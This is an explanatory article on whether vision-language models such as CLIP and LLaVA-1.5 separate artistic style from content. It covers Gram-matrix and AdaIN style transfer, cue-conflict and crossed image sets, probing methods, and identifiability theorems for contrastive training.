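# How Vision-Language Models Separate Style from Content

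## What style and content mean, and how a vision-language model handles an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, score how well a caption fits an image. Others, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3, write answers to questions about an image. Both kinds turn the image into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and everything the model later does with the image depends on those vectors. Researchers study whether the vectors represent an image's content (what it shows) separately from its style (how it shows it), and whether the model's answers depend on that separation.

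A colour photograph, a black-and-white engraving and a Cubist oil painting can all show a man playing a guitar at a café table. A model should give the same answer for all three when asked "what is this?" It can discard the photograph's colours, the engraving's hatching and the painting's facets, as long as enough remains to identify the man and the guitar. If the question is "what style is this?", the model should give three different answers. It then needs details such as the hatching and the facets, while the guitar seems dispensable. A model that has to answer both questions can't discard either kind of information at the start.

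The guitar only looks dispensable, though. Cubists painted a lot of guitars.

### Content, style and medium

Content is what an image shows: objects, figures, the scene and their arrangement. Style is how the image renders that content, through colour, texture, line, brushwork and the conventions of an artist or period. Medium is the material or technique, such as photograph, oil painting, engraving or pencil sketch. The three café pictures mix style and medium. "Photograph" and "engraving" are media, while "Cubist" is a style that a painter can use in oil and a printmaker in ink. Medium also limits style, since an engraving in black ink has almost no range of colour.

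Art historians have long resisted defining style only as how a work presents its subject. Meyer Schapiro's 1953 essay treated constant form as the core of a style, but also allowed constant elements, qualities and expression. In *The Status of Style*, the philosopher Goodman (1975) went further and found many faults in the familiar formula that subject is what an artist or writer says and style is how they say it. Suppose two historians write about the same period in similar prose, but one describes its military conflicts and the other its social changes. Their styles differ entirely because of what they say.

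Treating the choice of subject as part of style seems contradictory, because what someone says would then be part of how they say it. Goodman resolved this by defining the subject more broadly. Writing about battles and writing about the arts are two ways of writing about the Renaissance. Similarly, the different subjects that Vermeer and de Heem chose are different ways of depicting life in seventeenth-century Holland. On this account, some features of content are stylistic and some features of form are not. Abstract painting poses a further difficulty because it has no subject to hold constant while the style changes.

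For Goodman, a feature is stylistic if it helps to answer who made a work, when and where, and if it belongs to what the work represents, exemplifies or expresses. The second condition excludes the chemistry of a pigment and a painter's signature, even though both can identify the painter. A neural network classifier that responds to the letters of Picasso's signature will therefore name the artist correctly without having detected any style.

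*Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026), written by computer scientists and art historians, uses the wide definition. Citing both Schapiro and Goodman, it defines style to include contour, scale, colour and texture, as well as what a work represents or communicates. Its opening example is a crowded black-and-white engraving that a model classified as Northern Renaissance. Both the dense crosshatching and the monstrous creatures support that label.

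Art historians only partly agree on style labels. When six art historians from the team named the style of 50 artworks, their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their average agreement with the labels of WikiArt, the online collection from which the team drew its paintings, was 0.55 on a similar scale. A model's accuracy against such labels therefore partly measures how far it agrees with one contestable way of classifying the pictures.

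For a period label such as "Romantic", style and content probably can't be completely separated, even in principle. If forests are part of what makes a painting Romantic, removing everything about forests from a representation also removes some of the Romanticism. For Goodman, style can still be distinct from content as long as what is said "may vary nonconcomitantly with ways of saying". Works on many subjects share a style, and artists can treat nearly the same subject in very different styles.

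That is enough for an experiment in which a researcher holds the café scene fixed and varies its rendering. This tests style in the narrow sense of colour, texture, line and brushwork, and leaves out habitual subject matter. Elsner (2003), in *Style*, described a similar procedure, comparing like with like, as the characteristic strategy of stylistic analysis in art history. A test with period labels on real paintings addresses style in the wide sense, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

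### Style as correlations between features

Computer scientists define style and content more narrowly, in terms they can calculate. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced neural style transfer, a method for redrawing one image in the style of another. The method uses VGG, a 19-layer convolutional network trained to recognize objects. Each layer applies a set of filters to the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The method represents content with the feature maps of a fairly high layer, which preserve the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixel values.

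For style it uses a table of products between feature maps, the Gram matrix:

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

Here $F^l_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$. To get one entry of the matrix, take two filters, multiply their responses at each position and add up the products over the whole image. As *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) puts it in plain terms, the entry measures how often two features appear together. (People call these entries correlations, although the formula neither subtracts the mean nor rescales.)

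Suppose an image has only four positions, and one filter responds to blue and another to curved strokes. If both filters give the responses (1, 1, 0, 0), their entry in the Gram matrix is 2, because the strokes are blue. If the stroke filter gives (0, 0, 1, 1) instead, the entry is 0. Each filter responds as often as before, but the strokes are now some other colour. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters leaves the entry unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The Gram matrix therefore discards the layout of the scene and keeps the texture.

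To combine two pictures, Gatys and colleagues began with an image of white noise and changed its pixels step by step to reduce a total error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{content} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{style}$$

The content error measures how much the new image's feature maps differ from those of a photograph, and the style error measures how much its Gram matrices, at five layers, differ from those of a painting. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two errors. The photograph showed the riverfront at Tübingen, and the paintings included a Turner shipwreck, van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a seated nude that Picasso painted in 1910. The houses keep their positions in the results, but their colours and local structure come from the painting. The published images weighted style relative to content ten times more heavily for the Picasso and a Kandinsky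 than for the other three paintings.

On this basis the paper calls content and style "separable", meaning that one can manipulate the two representations independently to produce new images that make perceptual sense. It also says that complete disentanglement is impossible, because usually no image matches both the target content and the target style exactly. The paper's evidence is a set of pictures for the reader to judge by eye, and it doesn't measure how much of the photograph's content remained in the style representation.

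The definition deliberately leaves out global arrangement, which is a large part of Cubism. This limit matters for vision-language models. A Cubist painting the Tübingen houses would have broken them up and moved the pieces, whereas the algorithm leaves the houses intact and gives them a Cubist texture.

The choice of statistic is also partly a convention. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) extended the Gram matrix to pairs of filters from different layers, enlarging the smaller feature map to match the larger one. By the paper's count, VGG's 16 convolutional layers then allow $2^{256}$ ways to choose the set of matrices that defines style. One candidate paired every layer with a single high layer, on the idea that we perceive style in how low-level features occur with high-level ones, but it brought no improvement.

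Researchers compute the Gram matrix from VGG's activations; VGG does not compute it when identifying an object. Gatys and colleagues conjectured that a style classifier might do better on the correlations in this matrix than on raw activations, but most work on vision-language models is about whether the raw activations already separate style from content.

### The path of an image through the model

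CLIP is a contrastive model, trained to place an image and its caption close together in one vector space. Its vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors, comes in several sizes. A common large version takes an image 336 pixels square and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square. A linear map turns each of the 576 patches into a vector of 1,024 numbers, to which the encoder adds a vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also includes one extra vector, the CLS token, which starts out the same for every image and comes to summarise the whole picture by gathering information from the patches.

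These 577 vectors pass through 24 transformer layers. Within a layer, a step called attention moves information between positions, so that a patch of guitar string can take in something about the hand beside it. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector by itself. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h^{l+1} = h^l + \Delta^l$$

where $h^l$ is the vector at one position before layer $l$, and $\Delta^l$ is everything that the layer contributes there. The running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can take it apart and credit a share to each layer, or to a smaller component within one.

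After the last layer, CLIP maps the CLS vector to a single 768-dimensional image vector, which has to represent both subject and style. A separate text encoder maps a caption into the same space, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is their score. Training raises this score for matching image-caption pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. To classify the café picture, a user compares its vector with those of several captions, such as "a Cubist painting" and "an engraving", and picks the caption with the highest score.

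LLaVA-1.5, a generative model, uses the same CLIP encoder but takes the 576 patch vectors from the second-to-last layer and drops the CLS token. Its projector, a two-layer network, converts each patch vector to the width of the language decoder, the language model that writes the answer. The converted vectors join the word vectors in the prompt, and each decoder layer adds to all of them in the decoder's own residual stream. The decoder then uses the vector at the last position to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

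In the decoder, each position can use information only from the positions before it. LLaVA-1.5 puts the image ahead of the question, so the vectors at the image positions are the same whether the user asks about the subject or the style. The model can select between the two only at later positions, where the words of the question are. For this reason, and because the CLS token is missing, a result about CLIP's final image vector does not automatically apply to a generative model built on the same encoder. Where a researcher measures also matters. Limpijankit and colleagues recorded the decoder's residual stream as the model produced the first token of a style's name. A vector from that point may reflect the word about to be produced as much as the look of the painting.

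Three tools recur in this work. A linear probe is a linear classifier or map trained on a frozen model's vectors to test what can be read from them. A subspace is a set of directions in the vector space and all their combinations. Within a style subspace, the vectors would change when the style changes but not when only the content does. Ablation means removing a model component, a direction or an image region and measuring what the model loses.

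### Four claims about style in a model

Style is *decodable* from a representation if a probe can predict it from that representation. This is the weakest claim, because the probe may be relying on content that correlates with style. If every engraving in a collection shows a battle and every Cubist painting shows a guitar, a probe can predict style perfectly by detecting guitars. Real collections have milder versions of this problem. Limpijankit and colleagues found that a model associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the art historians in their study did, and a probe for Romanticism could rely on the same association.

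Style is *separable* from content if one part of the representation carries mostly style and another carries mostly content. Successfully decoding style does not show that it is separable, even when the collection is balanced. The difference between a photograph and an engraving might lie along one direction for cats and another for guitars. A probe can combine the two directions and recognize engravings of both subjects, although the model has no common direction for "engraving".

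A separation is *used* if the model's output depends on it. An encoder could have a clean style subspace that the projector discards, in which case deleting the subspace would change no answer. Testing for use therefore requires an intervention. Limpijankit and colleagues divided paintings into 16 patches and blurred the four that their probe tied most closely to the correct style. The model's log-probability for that style fell further than when they blurred four random patches, so its answer depended on those regions. But blurring a patch obscures both its brushwork and its objects, such as trees, and this test alone can't show which mattered. A model can use both style and content without separating them.

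A separation is *robust* if it also holds for styles, subjects and artworks other than those on which the researchers found it. For example, a direction might distinguish engravings from colour photographs for every subject in a test set, and removing it might stop the model from naming the medium. The direction would then be decodable, separable and used. But the separation would not be robust if the direction tracked the absence of colour and the model therefore called a black-and-white photograph an engraving.

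## Image sets in which style and content vary independently

An ordinary art collection can't show whether a model separates style from content, because artists who share a style also tend to share subjects. The WikiArt dataset contains 81,444 works labeled with 27 styles and 10 genres (subject matter, such as landscape or portrait). *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that landscapes, cityscapes and portraits are common subjects in realist, Romantic and Impressionist art. Someone who knows only that a picture is a landscape can therefore guess its style better than chance.

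Suppose a collection has equal numbers of works in styles A and B. Style A is 80% landscapes and 20% portraits, and style B is the reverse. A classifier that detects only the subject can answer "A" for every landscape and "B" for every portrait, and it will be right 80% of the time. Testing it on new works from the same collection won't reveal that it ignores style, since they have the same imbalance. If each style instead contains half landscapes and half portraits, the same rule scores 50%, no better than chance.

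Even when two broad subjects are balanced across styles, finer differences in content can remain. If the portraits in style A mostly show kings and those in style B mostly show peasants, a classifier can identify the style from the clothes. A crossed image set deals with this by showing every kind of content in every style, ideally with the same scene in each style.

The identity of the painter is also a confound. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) took 320 paintings from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. Ashton assigned each painting to a movement by a vote among the five paintings with the nearest CLIP vectors, which was correct 87% of the time. When the vote excluded other works by the same artist, accuracy fell to 77%, with a drop of 4 points for Impressionism and 20 for Surrealism. Ashton suggests that Surrealists prized idiosyncrasy so much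 that detecting the style is partly the same task as detecting the artist. The movements also differed in subject matter, so even the 77% may partly reflect content.

Separating style from content afterwards is hard. In the cases Limpijankit and colleagues presented, all the image patches behind each of the model's visual concepts combined elements of form and content. The alternative is to build or collect images in which style and content vary independently.

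### Cue-conflict images

An influential early attempt put the shape of one object in conflict with the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, using the slow style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues, and produced 1,280 images across 16 object classes. A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The shape bias is

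$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts answers that name the shape's class and $n_t$ counts answers that name the texture's class. Any other answer, such as "truck", counts towards neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, had 22.1%. The same architecture reached 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had taken on the style of a random painting.

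Later work found several faults in this test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a model recognizes either cue. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. When they asked people to identify the cues, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so people may have preferred shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

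The images also favour texture because style transfer applies it to the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by whitening the backgrounds and then gradually restoring them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the supposed texture cues also contain colour and pieces of outline. They instead suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. This suggests that the network depended mostly on local shape.

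Cue conflict is only loosely connected to style. Elephant skin is a property of elephants, so a network that answers "elephant" is still naming content. The shape bias also describes a network's answers rather than its internal representations, so a network that nearly always follows texture might still represent shape along separate directions. In a vision-language model, the answers can depend on the wording of the prompt.

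### How adaptive instance normalisation makes a crossed set

A crossed set needs far more pictures than the slow method can produce. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) found that this method took over a minute per image on their graphics processor, while adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) took 0.02 seconds. Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced AdaIN in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* to apply the style of any painting to any photograph in a single pass.

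The method first passes the photograph and the painting through the early layers of VGG-19, the object-recognition network that Gatys and colleagues used. This gives each picture a stack of feature maps, or channels. For every channel, AdaIN calculates the mean and standard deviation of the responses over all positions in the image. It then rescales the photograph's channel so that both numbers match the painting's:

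$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

Here $x$ is a channel of the photograph, $y$ is the same channel of the painting, $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Finally, a decoder network turns the adjusted maps back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained only the decoder. The training loss penalized differences between the output's feature maps and the adjusted maps, and between the output's channel means and standard deviations and those of the painting at four layers.

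If a channel's responses to the photograph at four positions are (1, 3, 1, 3), their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1. If the painting's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, AdaIN first converts the responses to (−1, 1, −1, 1) and then to (6, 14, 6, 14). The high responses stay in the same positions, which preserves the layout of the scene, but the mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. If this channel responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, the new image will contain a lot of that brushstroke.

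Defining style by each channel's mean and standard deviation leaves out information that the Gram matrix includes. If curved strokes move onto a blue area, the Gram matrix changes, but the mean and standard deviation of the blue channel and of the stroke channel stay the same. Another channel that responds specifically to blue strokes could capture the difference, and Huang and Belongie report that training with a Gram-matrix error gave similar results.

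Mussard and colleagues used AdaIN to cross 20 content classes with 20 styles in each of 12 photograph collections, for a total of 4,800 combinations. In the bird collection, 4,531 photographs became 90,620 stylised images. The team kept all versions of a photograph in either the training set or the test set, so that no test image was a restyled training image. The University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing* also used AdaIN, to cross 1,000 photographs with 1,000 paintings.

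Researchers can also reintroduce a confound at a chosen strength by removing images from such a set. For example, a set might contain cats and guitars in two styles, with 100 images of each combination. If researchers keep all the engraved cats and watercolour guitars, but only 10 watercolour cats and 10 engraved guitars, a classifier that detects only the object will label the style correctly for 100 of every 110 images, or 91%. The same classifier scores 50% on the full balanced set. Mussard and colleagues similarly reduced the minority combinations to 5%, 10% or 20%, but they were testing whether classifiers would learn the content despite a misleading style.

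### Why stylised images can make the test circular

In an AdaIN image, style means the channel statistics of VGG-19. If a probe on CLIP's vectors identifies all 20 styles in such a set, the vectors reflect those statistics, along with any characteristic grain or blur that the decoder leaves behind. It would not be very surprising if one image network picked up the statistics of another. The result does not depend on an art historian's idea of style, and the probe may have learned to recognize traces of the stylisation algorithm.

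The transferred texture in the cue-conflict images also seems to carry some shape. Kim and colleagues compared how well models recognized each class from the texture with how well they recognized it from silhouettes and edges. The results correlated, though they should have been unrelated if the texture carried no shape. Content in a supposed style representation might therefore come from shape left in the images' texture.

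The selection of styles and images can also make style and content look easier to separate than they are. Mussard and colleagues kept 20 of 50 candidate styles. On images in these 20 styles, a classifier retained more than 80% of its accuracy on the originals. They also left out images recognisable mainly by colour. These choices make sense if the objects have to remain recognisable, but they exclude the cases in which changing the style destroys the content.

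Using different algorithms for training and testing partly solves this problem. Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN for their training images and the slower method for their test images to avoid depending on one technique. But both methods use VGG features, so a probe could still rely on something they share.

Another control is to use the photograph as its own style image. Since $\text{AdaIN}(x, x) = x$, the decoder returns roughly the original photograph with the decoder's traces added. A researcher can use this version in place of the untouched photograph. Otherwise, "photograph" is the only style without these traces, and a probe can identify it by their absence.

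### Paired edits and naturally made images

Newer sets use image generators to redraw each source picture in several styles. *SCFlow* (2025) used ControlNet, a method that makes an image generator follow the structure of a source picture, to render 10,000 photographs in 51 styles. The set contains every photograph in every style, for a total of 510,000 images. *TRACE* (2026) used only some of the possible combinations, pairing each of 350 content images with 10 of 100 style images to get 3,500 results. With two edits of the same picture, a researcher can subtract one vector from the other. Whatever the vectors share about the content cancels, so the difference should mostly reflect style.

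That only works if the edit leaves the content unchanged, and an image generator may change it. Some style names in *TRACE* imply subjects, including "Hawaiian sunset painting style", "Cafe logo style" and "Professional food photography style". A generator could easily add a coffee cup to a picture of a dog in café-logo style. Style and content would then be confounded again, as in the art collection, but because of the generator's associations.

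*Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) reverses the pairing, with 134,000 training pairs that share one of 50 styles but differ in subject and background. These pairs can test whether a representation places two engravings close together even when one shows a cat and the other a guitar. The images are again generated, and the filtering relied on CSD, a network that measures style similarity, with manual spot-checks, so some circularity remains.

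Pictures that people drew, painted or photographed do not depend on a stylising network. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, which has 569,010 images of 345 object categories in six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick doodles, photographs and sketches. The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting", and 20 annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Its creators chose the classes partly by how easily they could find renditions, which were more plentiful for strawberries than for radiators.

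DomainNet and ImageNet-R are both unbalanced. Mussard and colleagues counted from 10 to 901 images per combination of category and domain in DomainNet, and from 1 to 204 in ImageNet-R. Keeping ten images per combination would balance DomainNet but leave only 20,700 images. Some style labels are also wrong. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted images into natural pictures and renditions. They found that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and in several DomainNet domains were of the opposite type to their label.

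Even with equal counts and clean labels, these sets would show the same kinds of objects in each style, but not the same scenes. A sketch of a dog often shows the animal alone on blank paper, while a photograph may include a garden and a child. Background and arrangement are content, and they would still help a classifier identify the medium. DomainNet's "painting" category also covers every school of painting, so the set's labels distinguish media more than styles.

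### What happens as content overlap increases

Balance is a matter of degree, and a controlled experiment has measured its effect on text classifiers. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained the language model RoBERTa to tell English Bible translations apart. They treated the translation as the style and each passage of five consecutive verses as the content. Their overlap parameter is

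$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the style $S$, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the content $C$ is known. At $\alpha = 0$, no passage appears in more than one translation, so the passage gives the style away. At $\alpha = 1$, every passage appears in every translation and reveals nothing about the style. To get $\alpha = 0.4$, Liu and colleagues gave each translation 40% of its passages from a pool common to all and 60% from a pool of its own.

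For the collection of landscapes and portraits, the same formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.72, because knowing the subject removes about 0.28 of the one bit of uncertainty about style. A classifier that detects only the subject still gets the style right 80% of the time, even though this value of $\alpha$ looks like a lot of overlap.

With two translations, a classifier trained at $\alpha = 0$ scored 94.9% on test data that also had no overlap. On fully overlapping test data it scored 55.3%, close to guessing. A classifier trained at $\alpha = 1$ scored between 86% and 89% at every level of overlap. All the test passages were new, so the first classifier had not simply memorized passages. Liu and colleagues assigned the exclusive passages in sequence, so each translation probably got its own stretch of the Bible, with its own names and events.

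The shortcut did not always replace style completely. With five translations, the $\alpha = 0$ classifier's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 52.1%, which is still above the 20% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues then checked how much content the trained classifiers retained. They froze each classifier and trained a linear map for each of two translations, so that the vectors for the same passage would be close together. They then measured how often a passage's nearest neighbour in the other translation was the same passage. The match was correct more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at $\alpha = 0$ and less than 10% of the time at $\alpha = 1$. All the classifiers began with high retrieval accuracy, but it fell faster and by more in those trained with more overlap.

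This experiment used one language model and text from one book. Its probe tests for the exact passage, so a vector that doesn't identify the passage could still carry its general topic. Liu and colleagues also retrained the whole model, whereas most probing of vision-language models leaves the encoder frozen. With a frozen encoder, a balanced set can stop the probe from relying on content but can't remove content from the encoder's vectors.

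For images, the choice of set limits which claims about style a result can support:

| Image set | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary art collection | Whether a probe can predict the labels of real movements | Whether the probe relies on style, subject or painter |
| Cue-conflict images | Which cue a model's answer follows when shape and texture disagree | Whether the model represents style separately from content |
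| Crossed set made with AdaIN | Whether a probe can read the transferred style when content gives no clue to it | Whether the result holds for style beyond VGG's channel statistics and the decoder's traces |
| Paired edits from an image generator | How a representation changes when the same picture gets a new style | Whether style alone caused the change, unless someone checks that the content survived |
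| Natural multi-domain set | Whether a result holds for pictures that no stylising network made | Whether the result is independent of background, arrangement and uneven counts |

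## Why training keeps or removes style

Whether an encoder's vectors contain style depends largely on training, which rewards the encoder for recording some differences between images and ignoring others. CLIP learns from captions, while self-supervised encoders such as Meta's DINOv2 learn from images alone, by comparing altered copies of the same picture.

Researchers call the alterations augmentations. Common ones crop the picture at random, flip it, blur it or distort its colours. The encoder has to give two copies of one picture similar vectors, and many methods enforce this with a loss called InfoNCE:

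$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(g(x_i), g(\tilde{x}_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{b}\exp(\text{sim}(g(x_i), g(\tilde{x}_j))/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ are two copies of picture $i$, $g$ is the encoder, sim is the cosine similarity, $b$ is the number of pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for $x_i$ from the batch.

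If the augmentations turn a Cubist painting's browns blue in one copy and green in the other, an encoder that records colour will place the two copies far apart, which raises the loss. The facets appear in both copies and in few other pictures in the batch, so recording them lowers the loss.

CLIP's loss has the same form, with a caption in place of the second copy. The caption "a Cubist painting of a man with a guitar" rewards the encoder for recording both the style and the guitar, while "a man playing guitar in a café" does not reward it for recording the medium.

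### Why images alone are not enough

Both methods need pairs because, without further assumptions, single images don't determine which factors produced them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this for statistically independent factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

The simplest case has two factors, content $u$ and style $v$, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors:

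$$a = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent and normally distributed, so a generator that used $a$ and $b$ could produce exactly the same collection of images. But changing only the style $v$ changes both $a$ and $b$. An algorithm given only the images can't determine which pair of factors is the real one. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any set of independent factors with a density.

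*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* concludes that separation requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice. The paper reports experiments with more than 12,000 models trained on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the paper found no way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

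Pairs of images supply some of the missing information. If two images have the same $u$ but different $v$, then $a$ and $b$ both differ while the sum $a + b = \sqrt{2}\,u$ stays the same. An algorithm can find the content by looking for what doesn't change between the two images.

### What the theorem about augmentations proves

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, an image and its augmented copy come from the same function $f$:

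$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

The augmentations leave the factors in $c$ the same in both copies and may change those in $s$. The paper calls $c$ "content" and $s$ "style" only in this sense, so an object's position belongs to $s$ if cropping moves it. Here, $c$ is called the constant part and $s$ the varying part, to avoid confusion with artistic style.

The theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth and invertible, so an image fully determines its factors. It also assumes that the factors are continuous and that every combination of them has nonzero probability density. The constant part may influence the varying part, but not the reverse. Every factor in $s$ must have some chance of changing between the copies, and small shifts in any direction must be possible.

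The encoder then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2\right] - H(g(x))$$

where the first term is the average squared distance between the two copies' vectors. The entropy $H$ measures how widely the vectors spread out, and it prevents the encoder from giving every image the same vector. With a very large number of other images in the batch, InfoNCE behaves like this loss.

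Under these assumptions, the best possible encoder *block-identifies* the constant part. Its output is $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so it contains all the information about $c$ and nothing else. "Block" means that the theorem guarantees separation between the two groups of factors, but not within a group. If $c$ includes an object's shape and size, every number in the output may depend on both.

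The proof has three steps:

1. An encoder exists that gives both copies identical vectors and spreads the vectors evenly over the output space. This is the lowest possible loss, so every optimal encoder must do the same.
2. Suppose an optimal encoder's output depended on some factor in $s$. That factor sometimes changes, so some pairs of copies would get different vectors, which contradicts step 1.
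3. The output therefore depends only on $c$. Since the vectors also fill the output space evenly, the map from $c$ to the output must be invertible, and no information about $c$ is lost.

Step 2 fails for a factor that never changes. If no augmentation turns an engraving into a photograph, an encoder can record the medium and still give both copies the same vector. Recording it also spreads the vectors out, which lowers the loss. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that a style variable with no chance of changing is by definition a content variable. The theorem still holds, but its constant part then includes some artistic style.

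That is a serious limit for art. Colour distortion alters the palette and cropping changes the composition, but neither replaces hatching with brushstrokes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect training with these augmentations to remove information about the medium.

### What happens in trained encoders

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theory on rendered scenes. Each scene showed one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. They trained a small network with different augmentations and tried to predict each factor of the scene from the network's eight-number output. For continuous factors they report $R^2$, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

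With colour distortion alone, $R^2$ was 0.01 for the background's hue and 0.61 for the object's position. With large crops alone, the hue score rose to 1.00 and the position score fell to 0.09. With small crops alone, the output predicted the background's hue perfectly, but a classifier identified the object only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven classes. The background's colour was enough to match two crops of the same scene, so the network could match them without learning the object. Combining small crops with colour distortion raised object accuracy to 100%.

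The theorem also requires the output to have exactly as many numbers as there are constant factors. In simulations with a larger output, the encoder used the extra numbers to record varying factors, because this increased the entropy. A real encoder's vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows how many constant factors natural images have, so the vectors probably record some varying factors too.

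Correlation between content and style causes a different problem, because style can then be predicted from content. In a simulation where content (the constant part) influenced style (the varying part), the network's output predicted style with an $R^2$ of 0.80, compared with 0.07 when the two were independent. The network did not need to store style separately for this to happen.

### Captions instead of augmentations

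Daunhawer and colleagues extended the theorem to pairs that combine two types of data, such as an image and its caption. They added factors that affect only one member of the pair. For example, a sunset's exact shade might affect only the image, and the choice of phrasing only the caption. Under similar assumptions, contrastive training again isolates what the two always share.

They also trained encoders on rendered scenes with generated captions. Every caption gave the object's shape, position and colour, but the colour name came from one of three palettes chosen at random, so the image did not fully determine the word. The captions never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour.

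The image encoder recorded shape and position well when its output had at least three or four numbers. When the output was larger, it also recorded the object's colour. It mostly discarded the factors that the captions never mentioned, however large the output was.

Captions on the web mention an image's medium only some of the time, which makes medium more like the object's colour in this experiment than like its shape. An encoder with enough room should keep it. Fine brushwork is closer to the spotlight's position, since few captions describe it. For an ideal encoder, the theory and these experiments suggest roughly the following:

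| Property of the image | Training with crops and colour distortion | Training with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Kept if most crops include it | Kept, since most captions name it |
| Object's position | Mostly removed, since crops change it | Mostly removed unless captions describe it |
| Palette | Mostly removed | Kept as far as captions name colours |
| Medium | Kept as far as line and texture reveal it | Kept as far as captions name it |
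| Fine brushwork | Kept unless blurring or resizing changes it | Mostly removed |

Both augmentation-based and caption-based training can thus keep some aspects of style and remove others. Real captions also contain indirect clues about style. For example, a painter's name doesn't describe brushwork, but an encoder may have to use the brushwork to match the picture to the name.

### CLAP: removing style by editing captions

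*CLAP* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the theorem to remove style from CLIP after training. In its causal model, content $c$ influences style $s$, and together they produce the image and the text. Content alone determines the object's label. Isolating content requires every style factor to change, which is hard to do with image augmentations. Turning a photograph of a dog into a sketch takes a lot of work, but changing one word turns "a photo of a dog" into "a sketch of a dog".

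They therefore trained on text. A template combined ten colours, three sizes, eight image types and two art styles into 480 prompts per class, such as "a realistic painting of a large red car". To augment a prompt, they deleted the size, colour, image type or art style, or changed the word order. CLIP's text encoder stayed frozen, and a small two-layer network on top of it learned to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(t_i, \tilde{t}_i; \tau) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(t_i^c, \tilde{t}_i; 1)$$

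where $\mathcal{L}$ is the InfoNCE loss. The first term pulls the full prompt $t_i$ towards its edited version $\tilde{t}_i$. The second pulls the bare class name $t_i^c$, here "car", towards the same edited version, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After training, Cai and colleagues attached the network to CLIP's image encoder as well, on the assumption that both encoders represent the same underlying factors.

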